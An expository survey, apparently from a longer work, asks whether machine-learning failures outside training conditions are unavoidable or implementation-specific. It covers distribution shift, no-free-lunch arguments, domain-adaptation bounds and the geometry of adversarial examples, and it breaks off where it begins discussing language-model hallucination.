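# Whether failures of learning systems outside their training conditions are universal or depend on the implementation

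## What the question asks and how it could be answered

People, animals and machine-learning systems all learn from limited experience, and they make errors when conditions differ from those they learned in. Some of these errors may be unavoidable, meaning that any system with the same experience and the same time to process it would make them. Others may come from how a particular system works, and would disappear with different software or a differently wired brain. The distinction matters because better engineering cannot remove the unavoidable errors. The two kinds are hard to tell apart because either can produce the same wrong answer.

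Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a neural network to detect pneumonia using chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health. A neural network is software that learns from examples by adjusting many numerical weights. They measured its performance by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The network scored 0.931 on new patients from the same two institutions and 0.815 on patients from a hospital network in Indiana.

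Part of the reason seems to be that pneumonia was much more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in the NIH images (1.2%). Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gives an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled test set, with no information about the lungs. Zech and colleagues also trained a network to recognise the hospital, and it was right more than 99.9% of the time for these two sites. The pneumonia network's AUC was 0.931 on the pooled test set, but 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. Its Indiana score is uncertain because there were only 39 pneumonia cases there, but it is no worse than the score at either training hospital. The network did worse in Indiana than on the pooled test set mostly because it lost the advantage of telling the training hospitals apart, which had little to do with lungs.

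Perhaps any learner would have used the hospital, because it did predict pneumonia in the pooled data and a rule that ignored it would have scored worse. Perhaps a learner with other built-in preferences would have relied on the lungs. The researchers also shrank every image to 224 by 224 pixels, which may have erased detail that a radiologist uses. They stopped training after three passes through the data without improvement, and longer training might have produced a better rule. The two AUC scores are consistent with all of these explanations. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports a similar failure, in which networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospital systems. Performance dropped sharply even for networks whose training images all came from one region.

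### Learners and mismatches

A learner is any system, living or artificial, whose behaviour depends on past data or experience. Its training data are the examples that shaped that behaviour. A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes a signal on. The standard way to set the weights is gradient descent, which repeatedly computes how the error on the training data would change with each weight and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error.

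Many different rules fit any finite set of examples equally well. A learner's inductive bias is its preference for some of those rules over others. Every learner needs one, because the data alone never determine a single rule for unseen cases.

A mismatch is a difference between the conditions a learner trained in and those it acts in; machine-learning researchers call it distribution shift. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) defines the absence of a mismatch as the case where the joint distribution P(X, Y) of inputs X and right answers Y is the same in training and in use. Then the average error of a rule f on n training examples, (1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where L is the penalty for a wrong answer, approaches its true average error as n grows, so good performance in training is good evidence of good performance later. Under a mismatch, training performance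 is less reliable evidence, and how much less depends on what changed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, sorts mismatches by what stays stable, and the table uses its categories for the three ordinary kinds. The day-and-night example comes from *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025).

| Mismatch | What stays the same | What changes | Example |
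|---|---|---|---|
| Changed inputs (covariate shift) | The answer that goes with each input, P(Y given X) | How often each input occurs, P(X) | A vision system trained on daytime images works at night |
| Changed frequencies (label shift) | What each class looks like, P(X given Y) | How common each class is, P(Y) | A disease looks the same at two hospitals but is rare at one of them |
| Changed relation of input to answer (concept shift) | Nothing need stay the same | P(Y given X) | The same hour and temperature go with a different electricity demand after homes adopt renewable energy |
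| Worst-case inputs | The task | Someone picks the inputs to make this learner fail | A photograph altered invisibly so that a network misnames it |

The terminology is not settled. Tamang and colleagues, for instance, also use "concept shift" for the appearance of new classes, such as when a classifier trained on cats and dogs has to classify a fox.

The problem in a mismatch is often a spurious feature, a cue that predicts the answer in training but not after conditions change. Relying on such a cue does not by itself produce errors, as *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (2026) shows in a model small enough to solve exactly. Training can pull the learner towards the cue whenever cue and answer correlate positively, but when the model includes noise, the learner's decisions follow the cue only if that correlation passes a threshold. Errors then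 occur only where the correlation in the new environment is below the same threshold, and the learner does worse than chance where the correlation is negative. The same trained solution can therefore be harmless in one new environment and fail in another, so a claim that a learner fails is always about a particular environment.

Much of the evidence concerns worst-case inputs known as adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly to make a learner misjudge them. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found them in deep image networks by searching for the barely visible change that most increased the network's error. In a later illustration, a network correctly classified a picture of a panda with 60% confidence, but after an imperceptible change it classified the picture as a gibbon with 99% confidence. A robust classifier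 gives the correct answer under every change up to a stated size. Adversarial training, the best-known attempt to produce one, trains a network on adversarial examples made to fool it.

### Five places a failure can come from

An error after a mismatch can have at least five sources, and they can combine.

Too little information is the hardest cause of failure to remove. It imposes a statistical limit, which is a bound on what anyone could learn from the available data, even with unlimited computing. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that if a spurious feature predicts the answer equally well in every training environment, nothing in the data marks it as unstable. A learner may still avoid using the feature through luck or a fortunate bias, but not because of anything it learned.

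A computational limit applies when the data are sufficient to determine the rule, but no method can extract it in a feasible amount of computing time.

A learner's training history is the particular set of examples it was trained on and their order. An error is due to this history, rather than to a shortage of information, if another history of the same length would have prevented it. Order matters because later learning can erase or distort earlier learning, an effect called interference.

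The learning program consists of the architecture, the update rule and the built-in preferences. The hardware that runs it consists of neurons and their chemistry in an animal, and chips and their number formats in a machine.

A universal failure is an error that every learner under stated limits on data or computing time must make, whatever it is made of. An implementation-specific failure disappears when someone changes the learning program or the hardware but keeps the task and the data the same. Errors from training history fit neither category well. They come from the data, so they can appear in every learner trained on it and look universal, but a better sample would remove them.

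This sorting resembles the vision scientist David Marr's three levels for explaining an information-processing system. *The Computational Primitives of Adaptation* (Page, 2026) summarises them as the computational level (what problem the system solves, and why), the algorithmic level (which procedures and representations it uses) and the implementation level (which physical mechanisms carry them out). The learning program belongs to the algorithmic level and the hardware to the implementation level. A shortage of information belongs to the computational level, because it depends only on the problem and the data. The other two sources fit less well. A computational limit spans the computational and algorithmic levels, because it is a fact about a problem but also about every procedure that could solve it in reasonable time. Marr did not mean this kind of limit by "computational". Training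 history has no level of its own, because the three levels describe what a system does and how it does it, but not how it came to do it.

### How universal is "universal"?

Claims of universality differ in which learners they cover. The strongest covers every learner, with any program and unlimited time. A weaker claim covers every fast learner, usually meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A still weaker claim covers every learner with a given bias, such as every network of a certain design trained by gradient descent.

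Much apparent disagreement comes from shifting between these grades. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) discusses a toy task, devised by Gilmer and colleagues, in which a learner must tell which of two spheres a point lies on. The spheres differ in size and lie in a space of many dimensions. State-of-the-art networks learned the task but still had adversarial examples near most points. A two-line program solves it robustly by measuring the point's distance from the centre and comparing it with a cut-off. Somebody who studies only networks could therefore call the error universal, even though it is not universal among learners in general.

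The strongest grade is also too easy to meet if any mismatch counts, because for any learner one can imagine a new world in which its answers are wrong. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore rejects the search for an algorithm that withstands every shift, and ties what one can prove to how new environments relate to the old ones. A claim of universality must specify which learners and which mismatches it covers before anyone can test it.

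### A worked sorting: why adversarial examples exist

Bubeck and colleagues give the clearest example of how to sort explanations. They define the goal of robust learning in terms of the true rule f, the learned rule h and the largest permitted change ε. The learner should minimise the probability that an input X has some change z, no larger than ε, for which h(X + z) differs from f(X + z). They then list four mutually exclusive explanations for why every known classification method failed at this: no robust classifier exists; finding one takes too much training data; finding one from limited data is possible in principle but computationally intractable; or nobody has found the right algorithm yet.

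Bubeck and colleagues cite work by Fawzi and colleagues for the claim that no robust classifier exists. That work models images as the output of a smooth function whose input is a long list of random numbers. Almost every point in such a high-dimensional space lies close to a boundary between classes, so small changes defeat any classifier. But people seem to classify images robustly and with few errors, so Bubeck and colleagues infer that the model's bound on robustness may be too loose to matter for real images.

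Schmidt and colleagues argue that a shortage of data explains the failures. They built a task with two clouds of points in d dimensions, where one example is enough to learn ordinary classification but robust classification takes a number of examples that grows at least as the square root of d. Bubeck and colleagues give evidence against a gap larger than this moderate one. They prove that for a broad set of tasks, relatively few examples are enough to find a robust classifier whenever one exists, though finding it may take exponential time. The failures could therefore come from computational intractability, an explanation they support with a theorem about a specially constructed task.

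The remaining possibility is that the right algorithm has not yet been found, and people who build defences work on that assumption. In 2018, the best known defence classified under 50% of images correctly on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, when the images were changed very slightly. Ordinary networks scored above 95% on the unaltered images.

In terms of the five sources, the first two explanations concern information, since either the altered input no longer determines the answer or the sample is too small. Intractability concerns computing time, and the missing algorithm concerns the learning program. None of the explanations involves hardware, and training history enters only as the amount of data. At most one explanation can be true for a given task, but spheres, photographs and speech could have different explanations.

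If people really are robust on photographs, intractability cannot fully explain why learning systems fail on them, because a brain also works in limited time. One reply is that evolution may have done much of the search in advance, in which case a human child and a freshly initialised network face different problems.

### Early positions

Zachary Lipton, then a doctoral student in San Diego, argued that nearly all machine-learning methods share the weakness that adversarial images exposed in deep learning. His essay, *(Deep Learning's Deep Flaws)'s Deep Flaws*, appeared in January 2015 on KDnuggets, a data-science news site, after the press had treated those images as a scandal of deep learning. Logistic regression adds up weighted features and turns the sum into a probability, so someone can flip the answer by pushing one feature among thousands to an extreme value, and a person who sees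 only a few features at a time may not notice. In a decision tree, switching one yes-or-no feature can send a case down the wrong final branch. For any linear classifier, one can find a point that is far from the dividing line, and therefore classified with confidence, but just as far from any data ever seen.

The image examples were surprising because the changes were small, so the logistic regression case, which relies on an extreme value, is weaker than it looks. Lipton partly addresses this by noting that a small shift is enough to change the prediction when a feature has a very large weight. He also grants that pixels, unlike most features, can only take values within a fixed range.

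Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the 2013 work on adversarial images, reported in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* that his group had produced adversarial examples for every model it tested, including nearest neighbour, which copies the answer of the most similar stored example. Deep networks after adversarial training were the most resistant models he had studied. He blamed excessive linearity, which makes a model more confident the further an input lies from the training data; one network classified roughly 70% of random noise images as horses. He argued that human brains do not make the same mistakes. Adversarial examples carry over from one model to another, so if people shared the weakness, the altered pictures would work on them as optical illusions, and they do not.

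Manheim (2018) makes a broader argument that includes people in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*. He argues that any intelligence has to simplify, because even the game of Go has more possible continuations than there are atoms in the universe. A simplified model fits where data have shaped it and is more likely to go wrong far from there. He concludes that this kind of failure is inevitable for both humans and machines.

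Manheim's premise is hard to dispute, but it implies only that every learner must err somewhere. Different learners could err in different places, and each particular error could still be avoidable if the learner made another instead. The premise is therefore compatible with the view that every failure observed so far in neural networks is specific to neural networks.

That rival view came from research combining machine learning and neuroscience. Networks that recognise objects well also predict the activity of visual brain areas, which led some researchers to propose them as models of the brain. Sinapayen (2021), in *Perspective*, notes that even proponents conceded that adversarial images might reveal "a fundamental architectural flaw" in such models. She argues more generally that two systems that fail differently at the same task are unlikely to work alike, whereas a shared success proves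 little about how they work, since planes and birds both fly but in different ways. She treats the boundary between success and failure as an identifying feature that can be compared across systems made of different materials.

When two systems fail differently, that suggests they differ somewhere, but not necessarily in their architecture. The cause could be the training goal, since sorting photographs into categories is a much narrower task than what a primate learns to do. The difference could also come from researchers' access to each system. Researchers find adversarial images by using a network's internal weights or those of a similar network. Nobody can run that search on the wiring of a living person's brain, so each person may have their own adversarial images that no one has been able to compute.

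### Three rules of inference

Researchers can find the source of an error by changing one possible source and holding the rest fixed, as Zech and colleagues did for training history. They drew five training groups of 20,000 patients, half from each of two hospitals. All five groups had the same overall rate of pneumonia, and only the division of cases between the hospitals varied. When the two hospitals had equal rates, the network did about as well on data from Indiana as on data from the training hospitals. When pneumonia was about ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the network's score rose on data from the training hospitals, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana. Since architecture, sample size and chips stayed the same, the imbalance caused the gap. Zech and colleagues did not vary the learning program, so the experiment does not show whether another program would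 have produced the same gap.

A single learner that avoids an error under the same limits refutes the claim that the error is universal, as the distance-from-the-centre rule does for the two spheres. Showing that an error is universal takes a proof, because however many learners fail, the next one might succeed. People are a doubtful counterexample for adversarial images because they don't work under the same limits as a network. Their data, evolutionary head start and computing resources all differ. Comparisons between machine-learning systems are cleaner. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) found that classifiers that model what the members of each class look like did consistently better under mismatch than the usual kind, which learns only to tell the classes apart. This suggests that the size of the loss is not universal, though some loss could still be. The benefit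 may also not extend to every mismatch, since the remedies that Goodfellow had tried without success against adversarial examples included a generative model.

An error that many learners share may not be universal, since it may come from something else they share, such as similar training data. Szegedy and colleagues found that an image alteration that fooled one network also fooled another trained on a different part of the dataset. *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) recounts an experiment that points to the data as the cause, rather than to an error that every learner must make. Researchers altered images so that a network would assign them to a chosen wrong class, relabelled them with that class, and trained a new network on the result. The new network scored up to 63.3% on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, where guessing gives 10%. The alterations must therefore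 have contained patterns that correlate with the classes in that dataset, and networks trained on similar images can all learn those patterns.

Biologists face the same difficulty with traits that many species share. Page distinguishes traits that related species inherited from a common ancestor, which need not be essential, from traits that evolved independently in separate lineages, which he takes as a sign that the problem itself requires them. By that standard most neural networks are close relatives, because they share gradient descent, a few families of architecture and often the same training photographs. Agreement between a network and a brain is better evidence of universality, though similar surroundings could still explain it. Sinapayen describes a network that was trained to predict the next frame of a video and was sensitive to the same visual illusions as people. She suggests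 that the illusions may result from the interaction between our visual environment and the ability to predict it. If so, a learner that learned from different scenes, or never had to predict, might not see them.

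## Proofs about information: errors that no amount of computing removes

### Two worlds with the same training data

The simplest proof that every learner must make errors compares two worlds that agree on everything in the learner's training data. The worlds differ on a region of new inputs, where the right answer is "yes" in world A and "no" in world B. A fraction g of the inputs the learner will meet falls in this region. Because the learner receives the same data in both worlds, it arrives at the same rule in both. The rule's answer to any input in the region is therefore wrong in exactly one of the worlds. The error rates in the two worlds add up to at least g, so the larger one is at least g/2.

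With g = 0.3, a learner that assumes it is in world A could make no errors there, but it would get 30% of inputs wrong in world B. A learner that flips a coin for each input in the region gets 15% wrong on average in both worlds. Every learner has an expected error rate of at least 15% in at least one of the two worlds, and more computing can't lower this limit because the data don't show which world is real. The minimum error rises with the number of possible answers. If there are ten worlds, and each gives a different one of ten answers to every input in the region, then any answer is wrong in nine of them, and the error averaged over the ten worlds is at least 0.3 × 0.9, or 27%.

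Suppose a shadow on the lung and a mark left by the scanner always occur together in a set of training X-rays, but only one of them is present in 30% of patients at a new hospital. The training images fit both world A, where the disease goes with the shadow, and world B, where it goes with the mark. A radiologist would rule out world B using knowledge of anatomy that the training images don't provide, so the proof doesn't apply to her. The bound is universal only among learners that can't rule out either world. For such a learner, a built-in preference for shadows would reduce errors in world A but increase them in world B.

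David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem, from *The Lack of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996), extends the argument from two worlds to all of them. If the training data give the answers to seven of ten yes-or-no questions, the other three can have eight combinations of answers, each a possible world. Any learner gets all three right in one world, two right in three worlds, one right in another three, and none right in the last. It therefore averages 1.5 errors across the eight worlds, even if it picks the rule that looks worst. Wolpert proves more generally that all learners have the same average error on inputs outside the training data if every possible world counts equally.

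The theorem depends entirely on that last condition. Most of the worlds in Wolpert's average are noise, where the answer for one input is unrelated to the answers for similar inputs. Nobody could learn anything in such a world, and animals and machines do learn, which suggests that ours is different. The theorem rules out a learner that is best everywhere without assumptions, but it doesn't imply that any particular error is unavoidable in the actual world.

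The two bounds also differ in how much data it takes to remove the error. In the two-world case, a single labelled example (an input with its correct answer) from the disputed region shows which world is real and removes the whole error. In Wolpert's average, a labelled example gives the answer for one input and leaves the others just as uncertain. Real problems fall between these cases, depending on how much one answer reveals about others.

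### Learning in one domain and acting in another

In domain adaptation, a learner has labelled examples from a source domain and must act in a different target domain, where it has few or no labels. The right answer for each input usually stays the same, so this is the "changed inputs" kind of mismatch.

One classical remedy is to reweight the source examples. If night-time images make up 10% of the training data and 90% of the images in use, each one counts nine times as much. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) states that this works when the rule that assigns the answers is stable and the source domain covers the target. With enough data, the estimate is then right on average, though it can vary widely from sample to sample. Reweighting cannot help if the training data contain no night-time images. Such gaps in coverage are typical of the high-dimensional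 problems in modern machine learning.

Reweighting can also do harm. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) describes pairs of tasks that look identical in the training data, where reweighting greatly improves the result on one and ruins it on the other. By the same two-world argument, somebody who has only the training data cannot tell whether to reweight.

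*A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) reports that proved guarantees typically limit the error in the target domain to at most the sum of three terms: the error in the source domain, a measure of how far apart the inputs of the two domains are, and a term for how hard the adaptation is in itself. In the best-known version, the third term is the lowest combined error that any single rule of the permitted kind achieves on both domains. A learner can estimate the first two terms from labelled source data and unlabelled target data, but estimating the third usually takes at least some labelled target data. The learner can fail even when the inputs look the same in both domains, because there may be no permitted rule that suits both.

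These upper limits on error show when adaptation must succeed. Ben-David and Urner (2012) studied when it can fail. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, they proved that the required number of examples can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under very generous assumptions. In their hard case, the learner has to choose between only two rules, one that labels every target input "yes" and one that labels every target input "no". Half of the source inputs are "yes" and half are "no", and the target domain consists of one of these halves. No pattern connects the inputs within a half, so the learner has to wait until an unlabelled target input matches a labelled source input.

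As with shared birthdays in a group of people, two examples are likely to share an input once the number of examples is around the square root of the number of possible inputs, or about a thousand examples for a million inputs. For small colour photographs with 3,072 values and 256 levels per value, this would in practice never happen.

The bound depends on there being no pattern among the inputs. If nearby inputs tend to have the same answer, a target input only has to be close to a labelled source input, and the learner needs far fewer examples. Unlabelled target data have some value even without that assumption. Ben-David and Urner describe settings where most of the large sample can be unlabelled, and the learner needs only as many labelled examples as in ordinary learning. This matters because images from a new hospital are much cheaper than diagnoses.

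Changing the learning program can remove some failures in this setting, because they don't come from missing information. Redko and colleagues recount a result by Mansour and colleagues about a learner that has several rules, each perfect in its own source domain, and faces a target domain that mixes those sources. A fixed weighted average of the rules can be wrong half the time. If the weights instead depend on how likely each source was to produce the given input, the combined rule is about as good as its parts. An error rate of one half therefore does not show that the problem is impossible.

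### What unlabelled data leave uncertain

*On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Dong, Liu and Mao, 2025) replaces the worst case with an average, because worst-case proofs are easy to dismiss as being about freak cases. Nature draws a world, made up of a source domain, a target domain and a true rule, at random from a distribution that the learner knows. The learner sees labelled source data and unlabelled target data, but doesn't know which world Nature has drawn.

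Probability theory then determines the best possible learner. It computes the probability of each candidate rule given the data, takes a vote among the rules on each new input, weighted by those probabilities, and gives the winning answer. Dong and colleagues measure the remaining uncertainty by the entropy of that vote, averaged over target inputs. Entropy is zero when all the weight is on one answer and one bit when it is split equally between two. They prove that this average entropy sets a lower limit on the error of any learner.

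In the two-world example with g = 0.3, if both worlds are equally likely, the remaining uncertainty is 0.3 bits per input, and the best learner gets 15% wrong. If world A has a probability of 90%, the uncertainty falls to about 0.14 bits. The best learner then answers as if world A were real, and its average error is 0.3 × 0.1, or 3%. The worst-case floor is 15% in both cases because it does not depend on how likely each world is.

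Dong and colleagues also give a version of the measure that uses only a finite sample of unlabelled target data. In principle, someone could use it to estimate how hard a mismatch is before collecting any target labels. No learner can beat the limit on average over the assumed distribution of worlds, but a different distribution gives a different limit, and nobody knows the right one for hospitals or roads.

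### The cost of robustness in examples

The bounds so far concern inputs that the training data never covered. A learner that already does well on ordinary inputs can also need more data to handle worst-case ones. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt et al., 2018) proves this for the task with two clouds of points.

The task has a hidden centre θ, a list of d numbers that are each about 1 in size. Points of the first class scatter around θ and points of the second class around −θ. The scatter is Gaussian (a bell curve), with a standard deviation in each coordinate of a small constant times the fourth root of d. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and the fourth root of 3,072 is about 7.4, so ignoring the constant, the noise in each coordinate is several times larger than the signal.

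One example is still enough for ordinary accuracy. The learner uses it as a template, multiplies each coordinate of a new point by the matching coordinate of the template, and adds up the products. The signal's contributions all have the same sign and add up to about d. The noise partly cancels, and its total stays well below d when the constant is small.

An opponent can exploit the noise in the template. If he can shift every coordinate of the new point by up to ε, he shifts each one against the template, which lowers the sum by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the template's coordinates. That total is mostly noise and is roughly d times the fourth root of d, so the attack succeeds once ε exceeds about 1 divided by the fourth root of d, or 0.13 here. Averaging m examples shrinks the noise in the template by a factor of √m, so the learner needs about ε²√d examples to withstand the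 attack. Ignoring constants, including ε², robust learning with d = 3,072 takes about 55 examples, compared with one for ordinary learning.

That calculation is for a learner that averages. Schmidt and colleagues prove a lower limit for every learner, which is smaller by a factor of about the logarithm of d. Again ignoring constants, the limit would be roughly 7. Both numbers are modest, which agrees with the evidence from Bubeck and colleagues that robustness seldom requires vastly more data.

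The limit holds for every learner because the noise is Gaussian and because the centre is random, so no learner can know anything about it beforehand. Schmidt and colleagues use a second task to show how much the form of the noise matters. In this task, every coordinate is either −1 or +1 and agrees with a hidden pattern slightly more often than chance. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to become robust, but a learner that first rounds each coordinate to the nearer of −1 and +1 erases any small change and again needs only one example. The need for extra examples in this task therefore comes from using a linear classifier and is not universal.

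### Why most points can lie close to an error

More data would not help if no robust classifier existed. In *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) use the geometry of high-dimensional spaces to prove that none exists for a broad class of problems.

Suppose a classifier perfectly separates two classes, one filling the upper half of a sphere's surface and the other filling the lower half. An opponent may move a point by 0.1 radians, which is just under 6 degrees, while two random points on a high-dimensional sphere are usually about 90 degrees apart. In 10 dimensions, about 23% of points are close enough to the border for this move to carry them across. In 1,000 dimensions, more than 99% are. On a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, the squares of a point's coordinates add up to 1, so each coordinate is typically only about 1/√n in size. In 1,000 dimensions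 that is about 0.03, so nearly every point lies close to the border. This effect is called concentration of measure.

A differently shaped border doesn't help. An old theorem, the isoperimetric inequality on the sphere, states that of all regions covering half the surface, a half-sphere grows the least when one adds a margin of fixed width. Shafahi and colleagues apply it to the region that a classifier assigns to all classes other than c, provided this region covers at least half of the sphere. They conclude that a random point of class c is either misclassified or within ε of a different answer, with probability at least

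1 − V √(π/8) exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2).

Here V is the ratio of the class's highest density to the density of an even spread over the whole sphere, so V = 2 for a class spread evenly over half the sphere. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 99% for n = 1,000, but for n = 10 it gives a negative number and so guarantees nothing.

It is debatable whether these altered points are errors. The classifier in the example is perfect, and a point that crosses the border then belongs to the other class. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) uses the same stricter definition as Bubeck and colleagues, under which the classifier must be wrong about the altered input. A perfect classifier therefore has no adversarial examples, but a slightly imperfect one still can, because concentration also applies to the region where it errs.

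Suppose a classifier errs on 1% of the sphere, and its errors all lie in one round cap, the arrangement hardest for an opponent to reach. In 10 dimensions, the opponent has to move points by up to 86 degrees to bring 99% of them into the cap, so the errors are practically out of reach. In 1,000 dimensions, about 8.4 degrees is enough. Under this definition, an opponent can then turn a 1% error rate into a 99% error rate with a small change, regardless of how the classifier is built or how much it has learned.

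Neither proof involves data or computing time, so both would apply to a brain as much as to a network. Their universality comes from one assumption, that the inputs are spread fairly evenly over the space. If V is large enough, the formula guarantees nothing in 1,000 dimensions either.

### Are real images spread out?

Mahloujifar and colleagues tested the premise on actual datasets. They looked for a region that contains a given share of the images and gains as few others as possible when expanded to include all images within the opponent's reach. A classifier whose errors fell exactly in that region would be as robust as the geometry of the data allows. They searched only simple regions built from boxes, so a better one may exist.

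They compared the result with a network that Madry and colleagues had adversarially trained. When an opponent could change each pixel by up to a fixed amount, the network failed on 10.70% of images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The best region, with about the same ordinary error, implied a failure rate of 8.28%. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding rates were 52.96% and 29.21%. When the opponent could instead change each digit image by a fixed total distance, another robust network failed on 20.00%, while the region implied only 2.12%.

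Concentration may therefore explain most of the remaining failures on digits under the per-pixel attack, but only a little over half of those on CIFAR-10. The search finds a region but does not provide a method for learning a classifier that errs only there. The rest of the gap could be due to a lack of training data, a computational limit or a poor learning program.

*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) reverses the argument by proving what must be true of the data if a robust classifier exists. A point is safe from changes of size ε only if it lies at least ε inside the region the classifier assigns to its class. In n dimensions, removing a layer of thickness 0.1 from a ball of radius 1 leaves 0.9ⁿ of its volume, which is 35% when n is 10 but about 10⁻⁴⁶ when n is 1,000. If a classifier is robust, nearly all examples of at least one class must therefore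 lie in such a tiny remainder. The 2026 study discussed below calls data like this "localised", which is clearer than "concentrated" because that word could mean two opposite things here.

Localisation alone does not guarantee a robust classifier, because two classes could occupy the same tiny region. Pal and colleagues prove that a robust classifier exists if the classes are localised in well-separated regions. They give an example on the sphere that Shafahi and colleagues used. One class is packed around a single point, with a density that rises without limit towards it, and the other is spread over the rest of the sphere. A single flat cut separates them robustly in any number of dimensions. The two theorems are compatible because V is infinite for the packed class.

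Pal and colleagues take people's good (though imperfect) robustness on natural images as a sign that such images are localised. This inference needs some caution, because a classifier that ignores its input can also be robust. If 95% of images show dogs and 5% show cats, a classifier that always answers "dog" is right 95% of the time under any attack, but its robustness implies little about where the images lie. The theorem also gives no general method for finding a robust classifier, which is a computational problem.

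Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) measured localisation directly in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*. They used photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and artificial images that a classifier must match to the program that generated them. For each class, they fitted a box around all its images, along the directions in which those images vary most, and computed the box's volume. For the seeds at 32 by 32 pixels, the average class box fills about 10⁻¹⁰⁶⁷ of the space of possible images. The volume shrinks even faster at higher resolutions.

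Shafahi and colleagues proved a version of the geometric result for images, which lie in a cube because their pixel values are between 0 and 1. With an exponent corrected by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, it gives a lower bound of 1 − U exp(−πε²)/(2πε) on the probability that an image is misclassified or within distance ε of an image the classifier labels differently, where U is the highest density of the class. If a class filled half the cube evenly, U would be 2, and this would be true of more than 98% of its images at a distance of 1. That distance is small compared with the cube's diagonal, which is about 55 for images the size of CIFAR-10's. But a class packed into a box of the measured size has a U of at least 10¹⁰⁶⁷, so the bound at that distance is far below zero and guarantees nothing.

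The boxes are rough estimates. Each class of seeds had only 300 original photographs, so the researchers made about 100 altered copies of each to have enough points for the calculation. Unseen photographs could lie outside the box. But the margin is so large that a moderate error in the volume would not change the conclusion about the bound.

In the same study, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues then attacked 192 trained networks, from four architectures with and without defences, and found that vulnerability does rise with resolution. They measured the average squared change per pixel value needed to fool a network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. As resolution rose from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels, this change shrank by a factor of about 6 for the most robust networks on food images, and by a factor of more than 20 on artificial images.

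The interpretation of this trend depends on how the change is measured. The larger images have 39 times as many values, so the total length of the change on the food images rose from about 2.0 to 5.2. The attack became less visible per pixel, which is probably what matters to a human observer, but the networks' borders did not move closer to the images in absolute distance. The study does not establish whether the trend comes from the images' geometry or from the networks.

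Daniely's *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) shows how a network could cause such errors regardless of the data. It applies the same kind of geometry to networks with random weights, as they are before training. Rotating the input of such a network is equivalent to drawing new random weights, so no input is special, and for almost any input, the network gives some nearby input the opposite answer. For a network that connects every unit to all 3,072 input values and has suitably symmetric units, the bound implies that changing the input by 18% of its length is enough to reverse the answer with probability at least 90%.

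This result makes no assumption about the images, but it covers only untrained networks. The theorem does not describe how training changes the weights, so it may explain how a network behaves at the start of training but not at the end. The result is also weak for convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, when they read raw pixels, because the dimension in the theorem is then the number of values at each position, which is three for a colour photograph.

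### How large a network must be to fit data smoothly

Some universal limits concern the size of the learner rather than the amount of data. Bubeck and Sellke proved one of these in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021). They measure a function's smoothness by its Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change. A small constant protects against adversarial examples because an opponent must change the input a lot to change the output a lot.

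A network with about as many weights as there are training examples can usually fit all of them. Bubeck and Sellke show that fitting them smoothly takes many more weights. If a model with p weights fits n noisy examples in d dimensions more closely than the noise warrants, its Lipschitz constant is at least about √(nd/p), ignoring constants and logarithms. Keeping this constant near 1 requires p to be around nd.

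CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so nd is about 154 million. A network with 50,000 weights could fit the labels in principle, but its Lipschitz constant would be at least about 55. With 1.5 million weights the minimum is about 10, and with 154 million it is about 1. These minimums hold for any training method because the theorem covers every setting of the weights. The calculation uses the raw number of pixel values. Real images vary in fewer independent ways, so the network they require could be considerably smaller.

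The result depends on several conditions. The inputs must come from a distribution that shows concentration of measure, or from a mixture of such distributions, and the measurements on images above give reason to doubt this for raw pixels. The labels must contain noise and the model must fit that noise, so a learner that accepts some training errors can avoid the limit. The weights must also stay within reasonable bounds, and the output must depend on them smoothly. Without smoothness, a model could store unlimited detail in a few extremely precise weights.

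The law also does not prove that large networks are robust, because it gives only a minimum size. A high Lipschitz constant means that the output changes steeply somewhere, but that place could be far from any image the network will be given. The law is therefore better evidence about why small networks can't be both smooth and accurate on noisy training data than about how often any network fails.

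### False statements and facts seen once

Language models, programs trained to predict text, produce fluent but false statements. Kalai and Vempala showed in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that some of these errors follow from the statistics of rare facts, even if all the training text is true and nothing changes between training and use.

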